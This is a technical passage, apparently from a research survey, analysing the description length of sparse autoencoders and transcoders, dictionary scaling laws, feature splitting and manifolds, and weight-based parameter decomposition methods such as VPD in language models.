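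Structure in the error can still save bits in other ways. Engels and colleagues infer that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions, and suggest adding a small dense channel for them. If half of the error in the GPT-2 example were in 50 of the 768 directions, a principal-components code for the residual would save about 250 bits per token, more than three times the autoencoder's saving of 68. The code could also adjust to the size of each token's error. If half the tokens had an error of 3% and the other half 11%, announcing which kind came next would save about 100 bits per token on average. The receiver may also have descriptions of earlier parts of the network. In Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions of those parts explained 6 to 10% of an autoencoder's error, so using them would save at most 0.08 bits per entry.

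Engels and colleagues split each error into the part that their linear formula predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In middle layers, at a fixed number of active latents, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. They suspect that it contains fewer concepts that a larger dictionary could still learn. When they trained new autoencoders on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear part did slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54% for the other. Both parts damaged the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't assume the nonlinear part is harmless.

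An experiment by Wes Gurnee, which Engels and colleagues cite, suggested that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful because they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size did. In follow-up work, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed in the direction from one real activation to another. A completely random change mostly affects directions that the network rarely uses, so it was probably too mild a comparison. When error is counted toward description length, squared error therefore can't be converted into damage to predictions at a fixed rate, since the damage depends on the direction of the error.

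The errors can also contain information that later latents need. The Alignment Forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error nodes destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it completely. A receiver who gets those later latents may therefore not need the earlier errors, at least for this one task. Charging every layer for its full residual would then count the same information twice.

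### A ledger for one dictionary

The table lists what the total description length could include for the autoencoder on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The amounts are calculated using 8 bits per weight and, for the labels, 60 characters per latent.

| Item | What the receiver needs it for | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Turning latents into activations | 154 million, once |
| Codes | Knowing which latents are active, and how strongly | 1,405 per token |
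| Encoder | Finding the latents in new activations | 154 million, once |
| Residual | Recovering the activations exactly | 3,903 per token |
| Borrowed parts | Getting from text to activations and on to predictions | Up to 992 million, once, for the whole network |
| Labels | Understanding what the latents stand for | 12 million, once |

No single receiver needs everything on the list. A receiver who has the network and the encoder can calculate the codes and the residual for any text, so the sender doesn't have to transmit them. The description then includes the dictionary as well as the network, so it is longer than the network alone. A receiver without the network must be sent the codes and residual for every token, and can't use the explanation on new text.

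Ayonrinde and colleagues are right to leave the encoder out of their message, because the sender does the encoding. But an explanation of how the network responds to new text must include an encoder or a replacement for it. One replacement is a search that uses only the decoder to find the latents that best fit each activation. Engels and colleagues tried this on autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, with the same number of active latents, and reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5%. The encoder's weights may therefore be unnecessary if the receiver can do more computation for each token.

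A person can use labels, instead of the encoder, to judge from the text which latents are active. In the GPT-2 autoencoder, a latent is active on 0.26% of tokens on average. If all latents are active equally often and independently, specifying which ones are active takes about 652 bits per token. A reader with perfect labels would need none of those bits. If each label covered every use of its latent but also applied to other tokens, so that it fit five times as many tokens as it should, the reader would still need about 235 bits per token.

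Overly broad labels seem to be normal. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations of latents are typically much too coarse to account for when the latents are active, and they count this as a major source of error in addition to the error nodes. Even for addition, where they could check a latent on every problem with two-digit numbers, they first thought that one latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Ten ordered pairs of final digits give a sum ending in 5, and only two of them consist of a 6 and a 9.

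## Does the scaling of dictionary loss imply a natural number of features?

The published loss curves don't imply a natural number of features, because they fall smoothly as dictionaries get wider. If a layer represented a definite number of features, and each needed exactly one latent, the error should stop falling once the dictionary reached that number. Latents should also stop splitting into narrower ones, and training runs with different random seeds should produce the same latents. So far, none of these signs has shown up clearly in a language model. A natural number would settle how wide a dictionary should be, and therefore how many bits its decoder takes.

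### A floor without a corner

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many widths on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and trained each one until its error practically stopped improving. They then fitted a formula to the share of variance left unexplained, L, for a dictionary with n latents, of which k are active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

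The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second, the irreducible loss, doesn't depend on width, and including it made the fit substantially better. The table gives the unexplained variance calculated from the formula. The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the widest trained dictionary.

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
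| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

If there were a natural number of features, the error would stop falling at a particular dictionary width. The formula has an irreducible loss but no such width. With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary removes 11% of the error above the irreducible loss, whether the dictionary has a thousand latents or a billion. The width at which the error above the irreducible loss equals the irreducible loss itself is not a natural number of features either, because it depends on how many active latents the researcher chooses. It is about 240,000 latents with 32 active and about 80,000 with 128.

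The floor can't hold at every width either, because an infinitely wide dictionary would have no error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from unstructured noise in the activations, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent, and when describing 768 independent, normally distributed numbers, one more bit can reduce the squared error by at most 0.2%. Noise would therefore look like a floor at any width a researcher could practically train.

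They also warn that comparing errors at different widths isn't fair, because a wider dictionary uses a longer message, which makes a lower error easier to reach. Going from 131,000 to 16.8 million latents adds 7 bits to the index of each active latent, or 224 bits per token with 32 active latents. Some of the improvement in the table would occur even if the wider dictionary captured no new concept.

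In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Their loss combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. When they divided compute optimally between more latents and longer training, the loss fell approximately as a power law of compute over the range they tested. As compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps.

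About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left 12 million live ones. The dead latents were probably the result of a training problem rather than a sign that the features had run out. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents when they took no precautions, but only 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary after they changed the starting values and added a loss term that revives dead latents.

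Both works studied a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent, which sets how fast the error falls with width, varied a lot from layer to layer. It was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through the network, where it came within about 0.03 of the value for GPT-4. So no single scaling law holds for a whole network, and a rule for choosing the width at one layer may not work at the next.

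But most of these layers had dictionaries of only two widths. Two points can't show whether a curve bends, so the power law at those layers is an untested assumption. Wider dictionaries in the suite also had different training budgets. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether particular concepts had their own latents. They gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation described that concept specifically. They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

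Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. The chance was even at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for all three of their dictionaries roughly coincided.

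If the rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. For a network as wide as Gemma 2 2B, such a dictionary would have 4.6 trillion weights, almost 1,800 times as many as the network. The largest dictionary showed no sign of being close to complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a latent in it. Templeton and colleagues note that a missing latent doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State together specify New York City.

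The frequencies of words and concepts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. Doubling the dictionary then adds about as many new concepts as it already had. The number of concepts must be finite, since a network can't learn a concept that never appears in its training text, but it could be very large. Suppose a network trains on 10 trillion tokens and learns any concept that appears at least 1,000 times. Its rarest concepts appear once in 10 billion tokens, and under Zipf's law the dictionary would need about 10 billion live latents to reach them. We should therefore expect no corner at 34 million latents even if the number of concepts is finite.

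The loss curve can't even distinguish this finite number from an infinite one. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), there are F features in total, and a dictionary of n latents captures the n most common. The error then comes from the features it misses, plus some noise c:

$$L(n) \approx C\,(n^{-\alpha} - F^{-\alpha}) + c$$

Fitting a power law with a floor to this curve gives a floor of c − CF^(−α), which is the noise minus a correction for the absence of features beyond the F-th. If the two terms are equal, the curve is a pure power law up to n = F, identical to the curve for infinitely many features without noise. We therefore can't infer F from the floor without measuring the noise separately.

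If there were fewer features than the dictionary has latents, each feature were a single direction, and training found them all, the error would already have stopped falling. A smooth curve rules out that combination. But if some features are not single directions, the error can keep falling after the dictionary has captured every feature.

### Latents around a circle

A network may represent a continuous concept, such as the day of the year, as a curved set of activations called a feature manifold. The simplest example is a circle. Suppose each activation is a point on a circle of radius 1, the latents point in evenly spaced directions, and only one latent can be active at a time. The mean squared error is then as follows.

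| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

The only feature here is the angle, and four latents already cover all of it. The other 28 latents reduce the error without representing anything new.

These extra latents take up space in the dictionary that could go to rarer features. Suppose the circle is active on 10% of tokens, and many simple features are each present with strength 1 on one token in 10,000. Going from 8 to 16 latents on the circle reduces the average error by 0.0037, while using those 8 latents for simple features would reduce it by only 0.0008, so training favours the circle. Going from 16 to 32 reduces the error by 0.00095, while 16 simple features would reduce it by 0.0016, so training now favours new features. The tiling stops on a circle because the returns diminish quickly, but on shapes where they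 diminish slowly it can use up most of the dictionary.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out the general condition. They adapted a model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity. Feature i has frequency pᵢ, proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and nᵢ latents reduce its loss to nᵢ^(−β). A large α means that frequencies drop off quickly, and a small β means that tiling yields slow but lasting improvements. The best dictionary with N latents minimises

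$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the minimum, one more latent must be equally useful wherever it goes, which makes nᵢ proportional to

$$i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is less than β, the number of latents per feature falls off so slowly that the rare features together get most of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as N to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling the dictionary would increase the number of features found by only 62%. In a simulation with one manifold among ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents found about 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents tiled the manifold.

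The loss falls as a power law in both cases, as N^(−α) when α is smaller and as N^(−β) when β is smaller. A researcher who measures an exponent of 0.16 can't tell from the curve whether it is α or β, and so can't tell whether every new latent captures a new feature or almost none do.

### Are real dictionaries tiling?

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real networks, and their evidence is mixed. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, autoencoders could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off, and β was only about 0.05. But when the feature varied in strength as well as direction, so that the points filled a thick shell, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder had apparently learned a set of axes, which can describe every point in the shell by activating several at once. They consider the thick shell more realistic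 and call this result probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

Their estimates of α are speculative. Scaling laws for language models suggest 0.07 or 0.34, if each feature corresponds to a unit of what the model learns. They also sorted the latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by frequency and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the slope in their model is −(1 + α), which would make α about −0.4 to −0.3. Their derivation assumes a positive α, but a flatter distribution leaves more latents for rare features, so the measurement still counts against tiling. The evidence is weak, though, because it assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature.

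Another test is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction. In a Gemma 2 2B layer, few latents had a very close neighbour, and in the one dictionary inspected closely, those neighbours were dead. This makes dense tiling of circles or other low-dimensional shapes unlikely in that layer. It is weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional shapes, where many latents can fit while staying far apart. In eight dimensions, for instance, 240 directions can all be at least 60 degrees from one another. The image-recognition network InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours, although some may have been duplicates.

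Zaher and colleagues directly estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations (the number of dimensions in which they vary locally) and the curvature of the surface they lie on. Across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variance in the scaling exponent. It also predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit better than layer position did.

Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real networks, so Zaher and colleagues separated them using 150 synthetic surfaces with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Each autoencoder had 32 active latents, more than enough to describe a flat surface, and reconstructed the exactly flat ones almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variance in how quickly the error fell with width. Curvature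 alone explained 51% of the variance in the error that remained at the largest width.

So part of the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula could come from curvature, even without noise. Sums of a few fixed directions form a flat surface, and a curved surface bends away from it. At the six Gemma layers with enough dictionary widths to fit a floor, the floors were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher. Zaher and colleagues call this only suggestive, since it rests on three layers in each network. The largest synthetic dictionary had only 4,096 latents, so the remaining error might have kept falling in a wider one.

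### Splitting has not stopped

If there were a natural number of features, wider dictionaries should eventually stop splitting the same concepts into more latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. The wider dictionaries also contained concepts that the narrower ones lacked. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

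*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, introduces stitching, a way to distinguish these cases by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction when added carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. Other latents mostly repeat what it already represents, and are useful only as replacements for the latents they resemble. Leask and colleagues found both kinds, so the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

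They then tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are at least indivisible by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Many latents were combinations of more general ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, decomposed into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Since a narrow dictionary leaves concepts out and a wide one includes combinations of simpler parts, there may be no width at which a dictionary is both complete and free of combinations.

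Description length can show whether breaking latents into more basic directions is worthwhile. The GPT-2 small decoder with 25,000 latents needs 154 million bits at 8 bits per weight. Suppose every latent is a combination of four out of 2,000 basic directions. Listing the four and their strengths takes about 72 bits per latent, or 1.8 million bits in total, and the basic directions take 12.3 million. If the combinations were exact, the decoder would shrink to 14 million bits. If they left half of each latent's squared length unexplained, the sender would still have to transmit corrections. The combinations would then save only half a bit per weight, or 9.6 million bits, which is less than the 14 million needed to describe them and the basic directions. They must account for about 64% of the squared length before they save anything. An interpretable decomposition, such as the one for Einstein,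 therefore doesn't necessarily shorten the description.

### What disagreement between seeds means

Training with different random seeds is a further test, because features that belong to the network should not depend on the autoencoder's starting values. Most latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders did not recur across seeds, and the share that recurred fell as the width grew. Paulo and Belrose describe the same problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

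Perhaps only the recurring latents are natural, and the others are filler. If so, the number of recurring latents would have to level off as the dictionary grows. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment, that number slightly more than doubled while the width increased 32-fold. The growth is slow, but two widths aren't enough to show whether it stops.

Disagreement can arise even if a natural list of features exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that activations are sums of a fixed set of features and shows that training can still miss them. In the paper's simplified loss, which considers one feature at a time, the error is zero whenever the dictionary reproduces each feature's contribution. If there are more latents than features, many dictionaries do this, and some contain none of the true features.

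An example with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the first feature is the direction (1, 0), the second is (0, 1), and a dictionary has two latents with decoder directions (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). When the first feature is present, the latents have strengths 2 and 1, and their weighted sum is exactly (1, 0). When the second is present, the strengths are 1 and 2, and the sum is (0, 1). The error is zero, but neither latent points along a feature.

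This dictionary needs two active latents for each feature when one would be enough, so a sparsity penalty or a count of bits would rule it out. Counting bits can't settle every case, because different dictionaries may have codes of nearly the same length. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to known feature directions, which greatly improved recovery on their synthetic tests. In a language model, those directions would first have to be found by another method.

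### The bounce in synthetic data

Code length could in principle show a natural number of features even when the loss curve does not, because it can rise again when the dictionary is too wide. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw this rise, which they called a bounce, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early study of sparse autoencoders. On synthetic data with a known number of features, the code length fell as they added latents and then rose once there were too many.

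The two-feature model of splitting shows why description length can bounce, falling and then rising as latents are added. Features A and B are independent, and each is present on 10% of tokens. A latent for B adds 0.47 bits per token, but without it the sender must describe B's contribution separately whenever B is present. If that description takes more than 4.7 bits each time, adding the latent shortens the message. A third latent for A and B together then adds 0.016 bits per token without saving any elsewhere. In that case the shortest code has two latents, which is the true number of features.

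The autoencoders that Ayonrinde and colleagues trained on MNIST digits had a similar minimum, but nobody knew the true number of features there. In a language model, such a minimum would be much harder to see, because needlessly splitting rare features adds almost nothing to the code length, and splitting features that often occur together can even reduce it.

Counting the decoder gives a clearer minimum, but its position depends on the amount of text. Suppose the Einstein concept can be written with three general latents, or with one latent of its own. At 21.6 bits per active latent, the dedicated latent saves 43 bits each time Einstein comes up. Its decoder direction takes 6,144 bits, so adding it shortens the total description only if Einstein comes up more than about 142 times. A concept with the same savings must appear about once every 7 million tokens in a billion-token text, but only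 once every 7 billion in a trillion-token text. Under Zipf's law, the best number of latents would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Minimizing description length can therefore give a width for a particular body of text, but that width isn't a property of the network alone.

### An upper limit from the weights

The network's size limits how many features it can use in its computations. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a network needs at least on the order of m log m parameters to compute m features. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

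One of these tasks, rearranging features into a given order, shows the reasoning. There are m! ways to order m features, so a network that can be set up to produce any of them must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is approximately

$$m\log_2 m - 1.44\,m$$

At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts, GPT-2 small holds 248 million bits, enough to specify an arbitrary reordering of about 11 million features. At 8 bits per parameter, the limit is about 42 million. These limits apply only to arbitrary reorderings. A reordering that followed a simple rule, such as moving every feature along by one place, would take far fewer bits.

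The limit is also far higher than the 300,000 latents in a typical set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and it covers only features that the network computes with. A layer's activations could represent many more distinguishable concepts than the network can use, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the length of the activation vector. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations can't separate the features the network uses from those it merely represents, because the autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on the weights that read those activations.

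## Does decomposing the weights give a shorter description than decomposing the activations?

Decomposing the weights can give a shorter description, but only if we leave out the helper network that finds the parts needed for each token. In the main published case, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million weights of a small language model. The parts in use have between 15 and 38 million weights, a better ratio to the original than most sparse dictionaries achieve. The helper network has about 540 million weights, so the answer depends on whether we count it as part of the explanation.

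### From full-size parts to rank-one pieces

The first method of this kind was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) derived it from the minimum description length principle. They wanted parts that add up to the network's weights, with as few parts as possible needed for any input. They also wanted each part to be simple, involving few layers and few independent directions within each weight matrix.

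They calculated the number of bits needed to tell a receiver how much each active part contributes to an output, using the formula Ayonrinde and colleagues used for latents. The formula is L₀(α + log₂ C), where L₀ is the number of active parts, C is the total number of parts, and α is the number of bits per contribution. With 10,000 parts, 205 of them active, and 7 bits per contribution, this takes about 4,200 bits, while listing the contributions of all 10,000 parts takes 70,000.

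APD was too computationally demanding for real networks because each part had as many numbers as the network had weights. Decomposing 28 million weights into ten thousand parts would take 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts would be active, and even on toy models only a narrow range of settings worked.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), used much smaller parts. They split each weight matrix W into subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces:

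$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent measures how strongly the input points in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. Describing it takes one number for each row and each column of the matrix. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, that is 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. The decomposition is therefore longer than the matrix if it has more than 614 subcomponents. For a 768 × 768 attention matrix, the limit is 384. A decomposition may need more than that, because networks can apparently carry out more computations than they have neurons.

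SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the rank-one pieces and extends the approach to a whole language model.

### Which parts can be removed?

VPD gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay at full strength. An importance of 0 means that we can remove it, completely or partly, without changing the output. To check this during training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by an ablation mask

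$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and penalises any change in the network's predictions. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.25, the mask can be anything from 0.25 to 1. The predictions should survive every combination of permitted masks. This excludes lookup tables with one part per training text, and it makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs.

Nobody can test every combination of values of r, so SPD picks them at random. VPD also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values that do the most damage. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents affect one output. Half raise it by 0.01 and half lower it by 0.01, so together they cancel out. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.09, but an adversary that removes only the subcomponents that lower it raises it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found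 that without an adversary in training, the worst masks could make the predictions worse than random.

The same example shows why complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. A network that fits many computations into few neurons will have small interfering effects like these, which are harmless unless an adversary aligns them. In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults. They admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

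### Charging for each use

Description length enters VPD in three places, starting with the minimality loss. This loss sums g^p over all subcomponents, where g is a subcomponent's importance, and averages the result over tokens. During training p falls from 2 to 0.4, so an importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the loss at the start but 0.16 at the end. The loss gradually becomes an approximate count of the active subcomponents, and a shorter list of them takes fewer bits to send.

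A count can't detect a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose each job comes up on 512 tokens in a batch, never on the same token. A single subcomponent for both is active 1,024 times, and two separate ones are active 512 times each, so the count is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such double use in some decompositions, so they added a frequency loss. If subcomponent c is important on N_c tokens of the batch, this loss is proportional to

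$$\sum_c N_c \log_2(1+N_c)$$

In the example, the combined subcomponent adds about 10,240 to this sum, and the two separate ones together add about 9,220. Splitting a subcomponent into equal halves always saves about one unit per use.

The justification for the logarithm is that a part used more often must be specified more precisely.

1. Storing a subcomponent's weights with b bits each leaves a rounding error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ.
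2. On each token where the subcomponent is important, the damage to the predictions grows as some power q of this error.
3. The damage adds up over the N tokens that use the subcomponent. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the sender needs

$$b \ge \frac{1}{q}\log_2 N + \text{constant}$$

Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify a value for q. The damage is zero when there is no error and can't be negative, so for small errors it normally grows as the square of the error, which makes q equal to 2. The rule is then ½ log₂ N bits per weight, which matches the precision Grünwald recommends for a parameter fitted to N observations. One subcomponent in the model's second layer, which helps it attend to recent tokens, is important on 99.8% of tokens. The rule therefore gives it about 10 more bits per weight than a subcomponent that is important once in a million tokens.

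This argument supports the frequency loss only if the sender transmits the weights again at every use. If the receiver gets the dictionary once, the extra precision is sent only once, and splitting a subcomponent almost doubles the number of weights to send while saving only half a bit on each. The frequency loss therefore suits a reader who inspects the active weights again for every token. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely because it worked in practice.

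### Merging parts that act together

The third use of description length is in grouping subcomponents. A mechanism may involve several matrices, so several subcomponents may belong to one component. If there are k groups, and group i is important on sᵢ tokens and contains rᵢ subcomponents, the clustering method minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

The term log₂ k is the length of a group's index, for a receiver who already has the dictionary. The term αrᵢ represents the group's weights, for a receiver who gets only one token's description. The constant α sets how much the second receiver matters. The dictionary's length is not included because it adds negligible bits per token over enough text.

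Suppose there are 8,192 groups, so an index takes 13 bits, and two subcomponents are each important on 1,000 tokens. The table gives the bits for these two with and without merging.

| How often they act together | Separate | Merged | Merging is shorter if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 26,000 + 2,000α | 13,000 + 2,000α | Always |
| Half the time | 26,000 + 2,000α | 19,500 + 3,000α | α is below 6.5 |
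| Never | 26,000 + 2,000α | 26,000 + 4,000α | Never |

Two subcomponents that always act together need only one index, so merging them saves 13 bits per token. If they never act together, the merged group makes the reader inspect a useless subcomponent every time. (The paper's formula for a merge uses the number of tokens on which both groups are important, apparently by mistake for the number on which either one is. Its rule for choosing α agrees with the table.)

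Merging also reduces the number of groups by one, which makes every index in the message slightly shorter. The table omits this saving, which totals about 1.44 bits times the number of tokens on which an average group is important. Merging two unrelated subcomponents that are each important on s tokens adds 2αs bits, or 13s if α is 6.5. The merge therefore shortens the message whenever each is important on less than about a ninth as many tokens as an average group, even if they never act together. A code with shorter indices for common groups would avoid this, because merging two unrelated subcomponents that are important on equally many tokens would then shorten the message only if α were below 1.

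Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without them, and they didn't tune α carefully. Their method compares importances only on the same token, so it can't group parts of a mechanism that act on different tokens, as the parts of an attention layer often do.

### Ten thousand live parts

VPD split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 subcomponents. It did not split the tables that convert between tokens and activations. At the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 were important on each token, or 2.1% of the live ones. Those 205 contain 0.3 to 0.8 million weights, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices. The 24 original matrices contain 36 to 90 times as many.

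Selecting parts makes the predictions clearly worse. As shown earlier, the pretraining compute recovered fell from 82% to between 8 and 27%. The adversarial test is even harder. It measures the KL divergence, which is the extra code length needed when the original model's predicted tokens are encoded using the altered model's probabilities. The divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps by the adversary to 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

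If these figures are in natural-log units, 0.83 is about 1.2 extra bits per token. Uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps, removing only parts that VPD had marked as unnecessary made predictions worse than uniform guessing. Some of this may be harmless interference that the adversary has aligned, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

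More encouragingly, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents as the main one. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew roughly in line with their width. Live here means active at least once in a million tokens. The main count of 9,972 included subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million, which should also pass this test, so the sweep presumably used a stricter threshold for being active.

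We would expect a stable count if the network had a natural number of parts, and sparse dictionaries have not shown a stable count. VPD's stable count is good evidence that it doesn't use extra capacity to split parts more finely. Bushnaq and colleagues also write in a forum post that apparent splitting in the earlier SPD experiments came from a mathematical bug. But the parts can differ between runs even if their number is stable. Between training runs with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity of the best-matching subcomponents was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.52 for the input directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, or 0.61 if they wrote to several layers.

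This disagreement weakens another test for splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of the latents in a narrow transcoder matched against a wide one. A match required a similarity above 0.5. If typical subcomponents don't reach that level even between two seeds, many of them probably don't have even one match in the largest decomposition, let alone several.

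A reader of the forum post asked whether the method depends on parts being important on only a few tokens, since the most important circuits may be in use almost all the time. VPD can find parts that are almost always in use, such as the subcomponent active on 99.8% of tokens. But the minimality and frequency losses both penalize every use, so they penalize these parts most heavily.

### Three ways to count sparsity

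Comparing VPD with transcoders requires a common unit, and none is obviously fair. A transcoder latent replaces part of a whole MLP, while a subcomponent belongs to one of the MLP's two matrices. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts: the active parts per module, the active parts needed to reconstruct one MLP's output, and the total number of active weights. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, the loss rose less with VPD than with transcoders at the same sparsity, whichever count they used.

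However, VPD is trained on the network's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the activations in each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders only worked under the conditions they were trained in. They were trained on the original network's activations, which contain no errors from earlier transcoders, and they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that did. Transcoders trained on activations with errors did worse on clean ones, raising the loss by about 1.6 to 2.2, because they had learned to compensate for errors that were no longer there. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

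For a receiver who doesn't have the original network, only the condition with accumulated errors matters, because the clean activations have to come from the original. The best transcoders trained for that condition raised the loss by 0.32, about as much as VPD did. So if the goal is a short standalone description of the network's predictions, neither method was clearly better in this experiment. VPD's stability is a reason to trust it more as an account of the mechanism, though.

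### Results on larger networks

In their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test, which applied VPD to one weight matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. A language model had to pick out the only one of five texts that didn't activate a given part. It was right 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing.

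Cao and colleagues also removed the parts that seemed most responsible for a chosen concept and checked whether the effect was confined to that concept. VPD's parts did no better than randomly chosen ones. These may not be VPD's best results, because it has several settings that need careful tuning and Cao and colleagues ran it themselves while proposing a rival method. In the intruder test that Bushnaq and colleagues ran on their own small model, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders after they filtered out low importances. Cao and colleagues tried the same filter, and the scores on the two larger networks stayed near chance.

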